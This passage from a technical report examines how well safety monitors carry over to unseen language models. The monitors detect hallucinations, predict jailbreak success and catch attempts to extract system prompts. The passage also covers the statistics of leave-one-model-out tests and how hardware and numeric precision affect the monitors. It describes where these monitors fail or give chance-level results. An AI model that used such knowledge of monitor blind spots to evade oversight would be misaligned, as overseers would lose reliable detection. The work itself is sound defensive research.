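of a model with *L*<sub>t</sub> layers, so layer 16 of 32 goes with layer 20 of 40. Within each pair of layers, an assignment algorithm can then pair up the heads. It computes the average of some feature at every head and picks the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total difference. If two heads average 0.9 and 0.2 in one model and 0.3 and 0.8 in the other, keeping the order costs 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and swapping them costs 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the algorithm swaps them.

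Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried this with the *lookback ratio*, a measure of how much attention a head gives to the prompt compared with the response so far. Matching raised the mean AUROC on held-out models from 0.515 to 0.571. The method is limited because heads with similar averages can have different functions. Their version also estimated the new model's averages from one response at a time, and using a batch of unlabelled responses might work better.

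One way to make inputs comparable is to use the probability that any language model assigns to each token it writes. Low probabilities are a rough sign of hallucination, and scoring text by them needs no training. This score had a mean AUROC of 0.598 in the same test, better than head matching. A trained classifier can also use these probabilities. *The Model's Tell* (2026) fitted probes to token log-probabilities to detect attempts to extract a system prompt. It then applied each probe unchanged to other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 4 to 109 billion parameters, and the probes kept substantial predictive power across many pairs of models from different families.

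**Ignoring the order.** A classifier can apply one small function φ to every layer–head cell, average the results and turn the average into a score with a second function ρ:

$$\hat{y} = \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varphi(A_{\ell,h})\right).$$

Reordering the heads doesn't change the sum, and the formula works for any number of layers and heads. The drawback is that the classifier can now learn that a particular head is informative only from how that head behaves.

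**Comparing with anchors.** Bakker and Louizos run a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, through every model. They join a case's activations from all layers into one long vector *g*(*x*) and record its angle to the vector of each anchor *a*<sub>i</sub>:

$$R_i(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}.$$

With 600 anchors, every model yields 600 numbers. If one model's activations were a rotated copy of another's, these angles would be identical, because a rotation *Q* leaves dot products unchanged: (*Qu*)·(*Qv*) = *u*·*v*. Real models are not rotated copies of each other, so the method works only to the extent that they arrange the same examples similarly. Adding a new model takes one pass over the anchors and no labels.

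A team can also learn a map from one model's activations to another's by running the same unlabelled texts through both, but this requires more data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), raising the number of paired activations for Qwen-14B from about 5,000 to 76,000 increased the mean AUROC of transferred probes from 0.763 to 0.873.

### LEMON's two tests

LEMON builds on the order-ignoring design. It treats tokens as nodes in a graph and attention scores as links between them, and also uses the token probabilities. The *per-cell* version processes each layer–head cell separately, much as in the formula above. The *mixing* version also passes information between heads and layers, while still ignoring head order. In each fold, Bar-Shalom and colleagues chose the settings using validation data from the training models only.

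The hallucination test uses RAGTruth, a benchmark in which models summarise news articles, answer questions from supplied passages and describe businesses from structured records. Its labels mark each stretch of a response that the source does not support. The AUROC for each held-out model is an average over the three tasks. CHARM is an earlier graph-based classifier that is sensitive to head order.

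| Held-out model | Token probability | Padded activations | CHARM | Matched heads | LEMON, mixing | LEMON, per-cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.578 | 0.529 | 0.455 | 0.613 | 0.714 | 0.749 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.523 | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.542 | 0.738 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.676 | 0.510 | 0.422 | 0.575 | 0.682 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.583 | 0.503 | 0.442 | 0.606 | 0.639 | 0.648 |
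| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.616 | 0.493 | 0.419 | 0.501 | 0.660 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.611 | 0.522 | 0.578 | 0.587 | 0.636 | 0.663 |
| Mean | 0.598 | 0.514 | 0.481 | 0.571 | 0.678 | 0.694 |

The per-cell version beats token probability on all six models, by an average of 9.6 points (hundredths of AUROC). But the two Llama 2 models account for 70% of the total gain. The average gain on the other four is 4.3 points, including a gain of 0.9 on Mistral-7B.

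Part of this unevenness may come from the labels. RAGTruth's human annotations cover the two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B. For the other three models, Bar-Shalom and colleagues used new responses labeled by Qwen2.5-32B. The per-cell version averaged 0.730 on the models with human labels and 0.658 on the others. Most of that difference comes from question answering, where the averages were 0.834 and 0.688, compared with 0.669 and 0.650 on business descriptions.

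Question answering is also where the data differ most. The newly generated responses stopped at 256 tokens, which cut off most of the answers. Bar-Shalom and colleagues audited 90 of the new examples and found that Qwen2.5-32B often flagged statements that the source supported, mainly in answers and business descriptions. So the lower scores on the Qwen models and Mistral-Nemo may reflect worse test data as much as worse transfer. Human labels for a few hundred of those responses would probably settle whether they do.

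For the jailbreak test, Bar-Shalom and colleagues appended the same adversarial string to 3,000 harmful requests and sent them to all six models. The monitor receives only the prompt and must predict whether the attack will succeed. Both the test prompts and the test model were new to the classifier. Attack success rates ranged from 7.8% for Llama-2-13B to 51.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. The first column of results is a training-free score based on the amount of attention from the end of the prompt to the instructions.

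| Held-out model | Attention to instructions | Padded activations | CHARM | LEMON, mixing | LEMON, per-cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.591 | 0.731 | 0.304 | 0.751 | 0.626 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.478 | 0.264 | 0.737 | 0.695 | 0.665 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.615 | 0.509 | 0.539 | 0.675 | 0.592 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.473 | 0.487 | 0.583 | 0.550 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.676 | 0.457 | 0.385 | 0.639 | 0.648 |
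| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.678 | 0.386 | 0.461 | 0.593 | 0.691 |
| Mean | 0.585 | 0.472 | 0.501 | 0.650 | 0.633 |

The mixing version has the best mean, but the simple attention score beats it on both Qwen models, by 3.7 and 8.5 points. Those are the only two of the six models whose prompts contained a real system message, which was 24 tokens long. The other four had a role marker of two to four tokens instead. That may have left the attention score with little to measure on those four models. If so, the test understates how well the score works with a proper system prompt.

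With padded activations, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.731 on one Llama 2 model and 0.264 on the other. A score of 0.264 means it ranked successful attacks below failed ones most of the time, and reversing its output would give 0.736. The mean of 0.472 therefore hides scores well above and well below chance. An operator with no labels from the new model can't tell whether the classifier's ranking needs to be reversed.

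The best version of LEMON also depends on the task, with per-cell doing better on hallucinations and mixing doing better on jailbreaks. A team choosing in advance might pick the worse version for its task, although both have a higher mean than every baseline in both tests.

### What LEMON's gain depends on

In ablations that removed one component at a time, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that ignoring head order is essential. When they replaced the order-ignoring layers with ordinary ones, the mean hallucination AUROC fell to 0.587, slightly below that of plain token probability.

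A small network trained on token probabilities alone reached 0.645, achieving about half the improvement from 0.598 to 0.694, so a team that can't extract attention maps could still get a good part of the benefit. The per-cell version without token probabilities reached 0.656. Extracting attention maps forces the model to use a slower attention routine, but the whole monitor added only 6–8% to generation time on Llama-2-13B, measured on one example.

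Two further experiments in the paper partly control for the test model's siblings in the rotation's training sets. In the first, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained on a single model and tested on the other five. Only 6 of the 30 training-test pairs were siblings, yet the per-cell version's mean fell only from 0.694 to 0.669. If those six pairs had averaged as high as 0.80, the remaining 24 would still have averaged 0.636, so siblings can't account for all of the advantage over token probability.

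The second experiment applied the six monitors from the rotation to ten more models and two new datasets, in which models answer questions from memory without a source text. The per-cell version averaged 0.677 and token probability 0.538, though on Phi-4-mini the per-cell version scored lower (0.551 against 0.597). The per-cell version averaged 0.68 on the six models with no relative in the training pool (two Pythia, three SmolLM2 and Phi-4-mini) and 0.64 on the three that were later releases or descendants of Mistral-7B, so having a relative in training did not visibly help. The individual results are uncertain because each test set had between 53 and 100 responses, most of them labelled by an automatic annotator.

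This is better evidence of transfer across families than the main rotation provides, but it covers a narrow range of models. All sixteen are dense transformers with at most 13 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. LEMON needs attention maps, which state-space layers do not produce, and it has no results on mixture-of-experts models.

### Other tests on unseen families

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a hallucination detector on whole model families held out from training. The study used eight models from the Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, training on two families and testing on the third, with seven benchmarks covering questions, mathematics, code and tool use. The detector relies largely on the distances between activations at different tokens, layers and blocks of coordinates. Its average AUROC on the Llama and Qwen models was between 0.79 and 0.83, compared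 with 0.71 to 0.74 for the best training-free method and close to 0.5 for each of four earlier trained detectors.

The training method includes a leave-one-model-out step, which repeatedly sets one training model aside and favours changes that improve the detector on that model. Without this step, the average score on the three Llama models fell by 7 to 8 points. CHORD's scores are higher than LEMON's, but they don't show which method is better, because CHORD evaluates whole answers and LEMON evaluates short stretches of text.

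One of the held-out models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model. The detector had trained only on dense Llama and Ministral models, yet it reached 0.81 on this model, about the same as on the dense Qwen models. One mixture-of-experts model is too few to support a general conclusion about architecture, but this test is close to the fourth row of the earlier table of holdouts, where the whole type of architecture is new.

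Bakker and Louizos got a less encouraging result with their anchors. They had six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen lines answer prompts from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and used Llama Guard 3 to label the answers. They then tested whether a probe trained on one model could predict the labels on another. They picked the source probe by its performance on the other models in the pool, without using the target's labels. They also tested models from three families outside the pool. A similar test, with a separate pool of four models, involved predicting whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct.

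| Test | Probe trained on the same model | Held-out model from the pool | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Maths correctness | 0.818 | 0.780 | – | – | 0.524 |

On BeaverTails, the scores fall steeply outside the pool. But only 1.0–4.8% of the newer models' answers were unsafe, which is about two to ten unsafe cases in 200 test prompts. The score of 0.575 has a standard error of 0.126, so it is compatible with both good transfer and no transfer.

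The maths failure is much clearer. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the information was there and the transferred probe missed it. GPT-OSS is the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, and Bakker and Louizos mention expert routing as one of several possible causes. Routing can't be a general barrier, since probes that pick out the correct answer to a multiple-choice question transferred to GPT-OSS with an AUROC of 0.944. That target is easier, though, because the correct answer is the same for every model, while the maths probe has to predict the model's own mistakes.

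Weak models were poor targets too. On one set of trivia questions, every probe trained on another model scored near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model in the pool, although a probe trained on that model did well. On another set, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, while transfer to the small model was near chance. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses from transfer when they measured the share of cases caught at a 10% false-positive rate, so AUROC somewhat overstates how well the transferred probes work.

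The results in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also vary by concept. The researchers used a learned map to transfer probes from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, and the transferred probes had AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.97 across five concepts. The highest was for sentiment, which is not a safety property.

Probes mostly transfer within a model lineage without any conversion of coordinates, at least from base models to their descendants. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes trained on base models to instruction-tuned and distilled descendants, and accuracy stayed about the same in four families. Transfer in the opposite direction worked less well in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, where probes from instruction-tuned models scored 0.717 and 0.700 on the Mistral and Llama base models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because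 the two papers used different data and instruction tuning may strengthen a signal that is faint in the base model. The first paper also found that the angle between two models' safety directions was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked, so a team should run the transferred probe rather than infer the result from a cosine.

### What a few labels add

A few labelled examples from the new model may change which method is best. To adapt LEMON, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it with a second output that tracks individual heads and layers, froze the network, and fitted a logistic regression to that output using labels from the held-out model. With ten labelled examples, this adapted version beat a logistic regression fitted to raw lookback ratios from the same ten examples by 2.2 points. With more labels, the two performed about equally well.

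*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports a larger benefit from transfer. Probes transferred without any target labels often matched or beat new ones trained on 500 labels. Adding 25 labels to a transferred probe gave better results than training from scratch on 25, but usually no better than leaving the transferred probe alone. The results probably differ from LEMON's because these probes already scored 0.93 to 0.97, while LEMON started from 0.69. A team can check whether transfer and extra labels help in its own case by plotting the score on a held-out model against the number of labels, for both the adapted classifier and a fresh one.

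### Reading the text instead

An operator can avoid the coordinate problem by always reading activations from the same model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested this by passing text written by one model through another and applying the second model's probe. Across five models, the AUROC was typically within 0.02–0.04 of the score on the second model's own text. Used this way, the probe is in practice a text classifier. It requires an extra pass through the reading model for every response, and it misses any sign of trouble that exists only in the first model's activations.

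Dedicated text classifiers are a strong alternative to activation probes when the harm is visible in the response. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared the two approaches on the same responses from Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen3Guard, a text classifier used without further training, had an AUROC of 0.996. Four kinds of probe had lower AUROCs, between 0.965 and 0.982, even though they were trained on Qwen2.5-32B's activations. However, all the responses came from one model, made by the same developer as the classifier, and the ten-model comparison described earlier found large differences between responding models.

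For an internals-based classifier, each fold needs a text-only baseline scored on the same cases. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* recommends this for every probe, on at least one dataset the probe was not trained on. The paper's probes clearly beat a text baseline on XSTest, but their advantage was much weaker on OR-Bench, a second set of prompts.

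## How much a handful of models can tell

In their jailbreak test, Bar-Shalom and colleagues scored LEMON, their attention-based monitor, on 750 prompts from each of six models. That makes 4,500 test cases, but a claim about a seventh model rests on only six observations, one per model.

### More prompts or more models

The result in fold *k* differs from the long-run average for two reasons:

$$R_k = \mu + u_k + e_k.$$

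Here μ is the average over all models of the kind in question, *u*<sub>k</sub> is how much easier or harder model *k* really is, and *e*<sub>k</sub> is the error from testing on a limited number of prompts. Let τ² be the variance of *u*<sub>k</sub> between models and *s*² the variance of *e*<sub>k</sub> within a fold. If the folds were independent, the average of *K* results would have the variance

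$$\frac{\tau^2 + s^2}{K}.$$

Extra prompts shrink *s*² and leave τ² alone.

The jailbreak test results are detailed enough to estimate both the sampling error within each model and the variance between models. The attack succeeded on 53 of the 750 test prompts for Llama-2-13B and 394 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. For the mixing version of LEMON, the Hanley–McNeil formula (a standard approximation for the error of an AUROC) gives standard errors of 0.041 and 0.021, respectively. Across all six models, the error variance averages about 0.0008, and the AUROCs, which range from 0.550 to 0.751, have a variance of 0.0052. Subtracting the error variance leaves 0.0044, so roughly 84% of the variance comes from differences between models.

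The standard error of the six-model mean is about 0.030. Using four times as many test prompts would reduce it to 0.028, while using twice as many models, with the same number of prompts per model, would reduce it to 0.021.

### Two intervals for LEMON's hallucination results

A *confidence interval* describes the average. If a team repeated the whole study many times, 95% of the intervals would contain μ. A *prediction interval* describes one new model, and 95% of such intervals would contain the next model's result. With mean *R̄* and standard deviation *s*<sub>R</sub> across folds, they are

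$$\bar{R} \pm t_{K-1}\,\frac{s_R}{\sqrt{K}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{R} \pm t_{K-1}\,s_R\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{K}},$$

where *t*<sub>K−1</sub> is the 97.5th percentile of the *t*-distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. It exceeds the familiar 1.96 because the team has to estimate the spread from very few results.

On hallucinations, the per-cell version of LEMON scored 0.749, 0.755, 0.685, 0.648, 0.662 and 0.663, with a mean of 0.694. The squared deviations from the mean sum to 0.0109, so the standard deviation is √(0.0109/5) = 0.047. With six results, *t* is 2.571, which gives a confidence interval of 0.694 ± 0.049 and a prediction interval of 0.694 ± 0.130.

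But the six models come from three families, and siblings scored alike. The two Llama 2 results differ by 0.006 and the two Qwen results by 0.001. Averaging within families gives 0.752, 0.667 and 0.663, and much wider intervals:

| | Six models | Three families |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Standard deviation | 0.047 | 0.051 |
| *t* | 2.571 | 4.303 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 0.645 to 0.743 | 0.57 to 0.82 |
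| 95% prediction interval | 0.56 to 0.82 | 0.44 to 0.94 |

The last interval, for the average of two models from a new family, runs from worse than chance to excellent, so it is almost uninformative. The spread is nearly the same in both columns. The interval is wider mostly because *t* is larger with three observations than with six.

With 100 models and the same standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.68 to 0.70, while the prediction interval would still be 0.60 to 0.79. The prediction interval stays wide because it includes the variation between models, which testing more of them doesn't reduce.

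The ten additional models in the same paper allow a check of these intervals, though only a rough one because the new datasets and small test sets add scatter. Nine of the ten per-cell results fall inside the six-model prediction interval, and the tenth, Phi-4-mini at 0.551, is just outside it. Only two fall inside the confidence interval, so using it to forecast the next model's result would have been wrong eight times out of ten.

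### What the intervals assume

Both formulas treat the models as a random sample from some population and their results as roughly normal.

Random sampling is the more doubtful assumption, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's average over domains also depends on it. LEMON's six models are all open-weight dense transformers, so they are not a random sample of all language models. If the next model is a hybrid or is two years newer, there is no particular reason to expect the interval to cover it, and any factor used to widen the interval would be a guess.

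Normality is hard to check with six values, but these don't look very normal. Two lie near 0.75 and four between 0.648 and 0.685. AUROC also cannot exceed 1, so its distribution has to bunch up near that limit. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* examines which scale brings such results closest to normal. A common choice is the log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). Redoing the calculation on that scale and converting back gives 0.55 to 0.81 for six models and 0.40 to 0.89 for three families. The scale therefore matters less here than whether the calculation counts models or families.

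In this dataset, half the models have human labels and half have labels from another language model, so some of the 0.047 may come from differences between annotators. Each fold's result also comes from training with a single random seed, so some of it may be chance variation in training.

### Folds that share their training data

The formulas also treat the six results as independent, which they aren't, because any two training sets in a six-model rotation share four of their five models. Bad labels for one model damage training in all five folds where that model isn't held out.

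Suppose every pair of results has correlation ρ, and each result has variance σ². The variance of the mean is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\bigl(1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr),$$

which *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) gives in an equivalent form. With six folds and a ρ of 0.2, the variance is σ²/3, as if the team had three independent results. The visible spread is misleading too, because correlated results lie closer together and their sample variance is only (1 − ρ)σ² on average. A team that ignored the correlation would estimate the variance of the mean as 0.8σ²/6, which is 2.5 times too small, and its confidence interval would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.6. The value of 0.2 is invented, but the result is not far-fetched. In an example with ordinary random folds, *Cross-validation* (2021) found a variance estimate 2.65 times too small, which also narrows the interval by a factor of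 about 1.6.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator can correct for ρ without bias for every distribution of the data. Intuitively, a shared error moves all the results up or down together, so it doesn't change the differences between them, which are all we can use from one rotation to estimate uncertainty. In their simulations with ten folds and simple linear regression, ignoring the correlations could misstate the variance by about as much as the variance itself. Splitting the same data again doesn't help, because the new results are not independent of the old ones. Rerunning a rotation with new random seeds averages out luck in training, but it has the same limit because the six models stay the same.

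The proof covers random splits of independent examples. Models that share designs and training data are less independent than such examples, so leave-one-model-out results are probably no more reliable.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested how much the training pool matters for LEMON by running all six trained monitors on each of the ten additional models. The standard deviation was typically 0.017 between monitors, compared with 0.082 between the ten models. They conclude that the choice of training pool barely matters. That is probably right when only one training model is swapped, but any two of the monitors shared four of their five training models, so the comparison can't show what an entirely different pool would have done.

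The rotation still seems a sound design. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, rotating through equal folds has the lowest variance among the usual ways of splitting a dataset because, unlike repeated random splits, it uses every observation equally often for training and for testing. The theory also assumes independent observations, but holding out every model once still seems better than picking held-out models at random. The rotation makes good use of six models, but it gives a poor estimate of its own uncertainty.

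### How clinical researchers handle the same problem

Medical researchers often build a risk score from patients in several hospitals and want to know how well it will work in another. To estimate this, they hold out each hospital in turn, just as leave-one-model-out testing holds out each model. They call this method *internal-external cross-validation*.

de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data*, warn against simply averaging the held-out results, since that ignores how much they vary within and between hospitals. They recommend a random-effects meta-analysis, which is the model from the start of this section with a separate error variance *s*<sub>k</sub>² for each fold. Each result gets the weight

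$$w_k = \frac{1}{s_k^2 + \hat{\tau}^2},$$

so a small, noisy test set counts for less. The prediction interval is then

$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{K-2}\sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\hat{\mu})^2}.$$

For the mixing version of LEMON on jailbreaks, this gives a mean of 0.647 and an interval of about 0.45 to 0.85. The simple formula gives 0.650 and almost the same interval, because τ² is so much larger than the errors within folds that the weights barely matter. Both intervals include 0.5, so the jailbreak test does not rule out that the monitor would be useless on a seventh model.

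The results can also be reassuring. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes a score for predicting which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate, developed using data from 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. The score's AUROC ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77 across the held-out regions. With less data, *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications* could use only 7 of its 11 hospitals, because the others had fewer than 50 patients each, but still calculated prediction intervals for a new hospital.

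Statisticians disagree somewhat about how much to trust these intervals when *K* is small. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many scenarios and counted how often the 95% interval contained a new result. With five studies of equal size, the interval contained it 94.9% of the time when the variance between studies was ten times the variance within them, and 92.8% of the time when the two were equal. With ten studies and equal variances, the figure was 88.3%. The ratio in LEMON's jailbreak test is about five, towards the favourable end.

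de Jong and colleagues are more pessimistic, and write that no available method can reliably estimate the variation between clusters when there are fewer than ten. Both can be right. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that the 95% is an average over many intervals. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly every possible new result, while some cover far fewer than 95% of them. A team with a single interval can't tell which sort it has. For LEMON's hallucination results, the standard deviation of 0.047 has a 95% confidence interval of its own, from 0.029 to 0.115, even if the six results are independent and normal.

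Mátrai and colleagues also find no convincing theoretical basis for using *K* − 2 degrees of freedom. Using *K* − 2 makes little difference with six models, but with three families it leaves one degree of freedom and raises *t* to 12.7. The interval for hallucinations then becomes −0.05 to 1.44, which is wider than the range of possible AUROCs.

### Comparing two classifiers

When a team compares two classifiers, it should subtract their scores fold by fold before calculating anything else. Some models are hard for every classifier, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. On hallucinations, the scores of the per-cell and mixing versions of LEMON have standard deviations of 0.047 and 0.041 across the six models, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of only 0.013.

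The simplest test counts wins. If two classifiers are equally good, each is equally likely to win on any given model, and the chance that one of them wins all *K* folds is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{K}.$$

The per-cell version beat plain token probability on all six models, which gives *p* = 0.03. It also won in all three families, but that gives *p* = 0.25, the same as the chance of three fair coins all landing the same way up. Winning on all five of five folds would still give *p* = 0.06, so this test cannot reach the conventional 0.05 threshold with fewer than six independent groups.

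Counting wins ignores their size. LEMON's six leads over token probability range from 0.009 to 0.232, with a mean of 0.096. The 95% confidence interval for the mean lead is 0.005 to 0.186, which just excludes zero. The prediction interval for a seventh model is −0.14 to 0.33, so a loss would not be surprising. LEMON did lose to token probability on one of the ten additional models, Phi-4-mini.

A second comparison in the same data is a good reason to distrust *p* = 0.03. The per-cell version also beat the mixing version on all six models, by an average of 0.016, but on the ten additional models, with new datasets, it won five times and lost five times. The new datasets may favour the mixing version, or the six folds, being related, may have provided less evidence than six independent ones would.

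### When no model fails

Sometimes a team cares only whether the classifier clears some minimum on each model, such as catching half of all attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose it clears the minimum on all *n* models tested. If the true share of models on which it fails is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>. The largest *q* that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

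$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Independent models tested, none failing | Failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Six successes out of six are compatible with a classifier that fails on more than a third of models. It takes 59 successes without a failure to bring the highest compatible failure rate below 5%, and few teams have that many models, let alone that many unrelated ones.

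For example, all sixteen of LEMON's hallucination results are above 0.5. If the sixteen models were independent, LEMON would do no better than chance on at most 17% of models. But Bar-Shalom and colleagues count six architecture families among the sixteen, and treating only the families as independent raises the bound to 39%. The bound also requires the team to set the minimum score before seeing the results, because otherwise it can always choose one just below the worst result.

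### The mean, the worst fold and the spread

The mean is the right number for a company that runs one classifier on dozens of models and cares about overall performance. It is also a reasonable way to choose between methods, but it is an unreliable forecast for a single new model. Of LEMON's six hallucination results, only Mistral-7B's 0.685 was within 0.03 of the mean.

The worst fold is more useful to that person, and the chance that a new model scores below it can be calculated without assuming normality. If the new model is drawn from the same population as the *K* tested ones, each of the *K* + 1 models is equally likely to score lowest, so that chance is 1/(*K* + 1). This is 14% for six models and 25% for three families, and reaching 5% takes 19 models. Five of the ten additional models scored below LEMON's worst hallucination result of 0.648, whereas the formula predicts one or two.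 Small test sets and new kinds of questions probably explain part of the excess, but it suggests that the ten were not drawn from the same population as the six.

A low score can also be partly bad luck, especially in a fold with few harmful cases, such as Llama-2-13B's, which has 53. A team should therefore test the lowest-scoring model on more prompts before drawing conclusions from its score.

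A deployer can use the spread to decide whether to test the new model before relying on the classifier. The COVID-19 score's results were uniform enough that a tenth region could reasonably rely on the average. For LEMON on jailbreaks, the forecast for a seventh model is 0.65 ± 0.20. Labelling 750 cases from that model would narrow the uncertainty to between ±0.04 and ±0.08, depending on how many of the attacks succeed.

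## What a result from one hardware and runtime leaves untested

Testers who forecast results for a seventh model from six others assume that its operator will run it the way they ran those six. Researchers often run every model on a single machine. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, used one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tracked how strongly each model favoured refusal words over compliance words while it responded to a jailbreak. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, trained probes to predict whether a tool-using AI agent will obey an instruction an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page. The activations for the main results came from one L40S, a data-centre GPU. A company that serves models to customers may use several types of GPU and more than one inference engine.

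### What the folds can estimate

The score that a classifier gives a case depends on the prompt, the monitored model *k*, the hardware *h* and the runtime *r*. A fold summarises many prompts, so its result depends on the other three:

$$R_{k,h,r} = \mu + u_k + v_{h,r} + w_{k,h,r} + e_{k,h,r}.$$

As before, *u*<sub>k</sub> is how much easier or harder model *k* is than average, and *e* is the error from testing on a limited number of prompts. The new term *v* is the effect that a serving setup has on all models alike. The other new term, *w*, is the interaction, meaning the extra effect of that setup on this particular model. If every model ran on the same setup, which we can label 0, the equation becomes

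$$R_k = (\mu + v_0) + (u_k + w_{k,0}) + e_k,$$

and the results give no way to separate the terms inside either bracket. Suppose a classifier averages 0.85 on the tested setup and would average 0.70 on another. The folds will settle on 0.85 however many models the team adds. They estimate transfer between models under setup 0, and they contain no information about the effect of changing it.

The effect of numerical precision can differ drastically between models. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three models with fp32, which uses 32 bits per number, and with the 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B worked in all three formats. Gemma-3-4B worked in fp32 and bf16, but in fp16 its activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number that format can hold, and every activation vector recorded from the midpoint of the model onwards was invalid. Testing all three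 models only in bf16, or only Llama and Qwen in fp16, would have missed this. This particular failure is easy to notice because the model can't write sensible text either.

A test on one setup is still useful, because a bad result on any fold counts against the claim that the classifier works on every model and on every setup, as long as people use the setup tested. For example, one of Park and colleagues' measures is the point in a response at which words of refusal first become more likely than words of compliance. For jailbreaks with a machine-optimised suffix, it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.987 on Llama, though only five attacks succeeded. On Qwen, where 46 of 60 attacks succeeded, the AUROC was 0.519, which is enough to show, without testing other hardware, that this measure doesn't work on every model.

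If the classifier does well on every held-out model, the team has evidence that it doesn't depend on the quirks of a single model, but only on the hardware and runtime tested. That evidence is limited because testing only a handful of models gives wide uncertainty intervals.

Keeping the hardware and software fixed also helps when a team compares two classifiers, because any effect common to both cancels out when the team subtracts one score from the other. If the setup affects the classifiers differently, as it might with a probe and a text classifier, the effects don't fully cancel, and a different setup could reverse which one scores higher.

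### When model and hardware change together

Large models need more memory, so a team may run its small models on one type of GPU and its large ones on another. This is worse than using a single setup for all of them, because a bad score on a large model could come from either the model or the GPU.

Khatri ran the two 8-billion-parameter models on an A100 GPU and kept the smaller Gemma on an L4, because each larger model's fp32 weights take up about 32 GB, more than an L4 can hold. One experiment then checked whether the activations at the end of a prompt changed with the *batch size*, the number of requests the GPU processes together.

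| fp32 model | L4 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Tiny differences, about 0.00005% of the vector's length | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Too large to run | 99.9–100% of vectors identical to the last bit |

The contrast could come from the GPUs or the models, and Khatri says the data can't show which. Running Gemma on the A100 would help. If its activations became identical too, the differences would have come from the L4, at least for that model.

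The answer matters little here, but the same pattern can ruin a test of a safety classifier. Suppose the classifier has an AUROC of 0.90 on a small model running on the L4 and 0.80 on a large one running on the A100. Either model size or the GPU could explain the whole difference. If the small model were run on the A100, its AUROC would stay at 0.90 if size is the cause and drop to 0.80 if the GPU is. Moving the large model to another GPU would raise its AUROC to 0.90 if the GPU is the cause, but leave it at 0.80 if size is.

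Testing more prompts, or more large models on the A100, won't separate the effect of model size from the effect of GPU type. A regression can't adjust for the GPU either, because model size and GPU type are perfectly correlated in the data.

In the rotation, holding out all the large models also holds out the A100. A good score on that fold means the classifier handled new models and a new GPU at once. If the score is bad, the team can't tell which change caused the problem, so it doesn't know what to fix. Running at least some models on both GPUs, as in a crossed design, helps separate the two effects.

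### How rounding changes the text

Changing the hardware or runtime affects the numbers a classifier takes as input. Computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between setups. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00 because each 0.004 is lost to rounding, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01.

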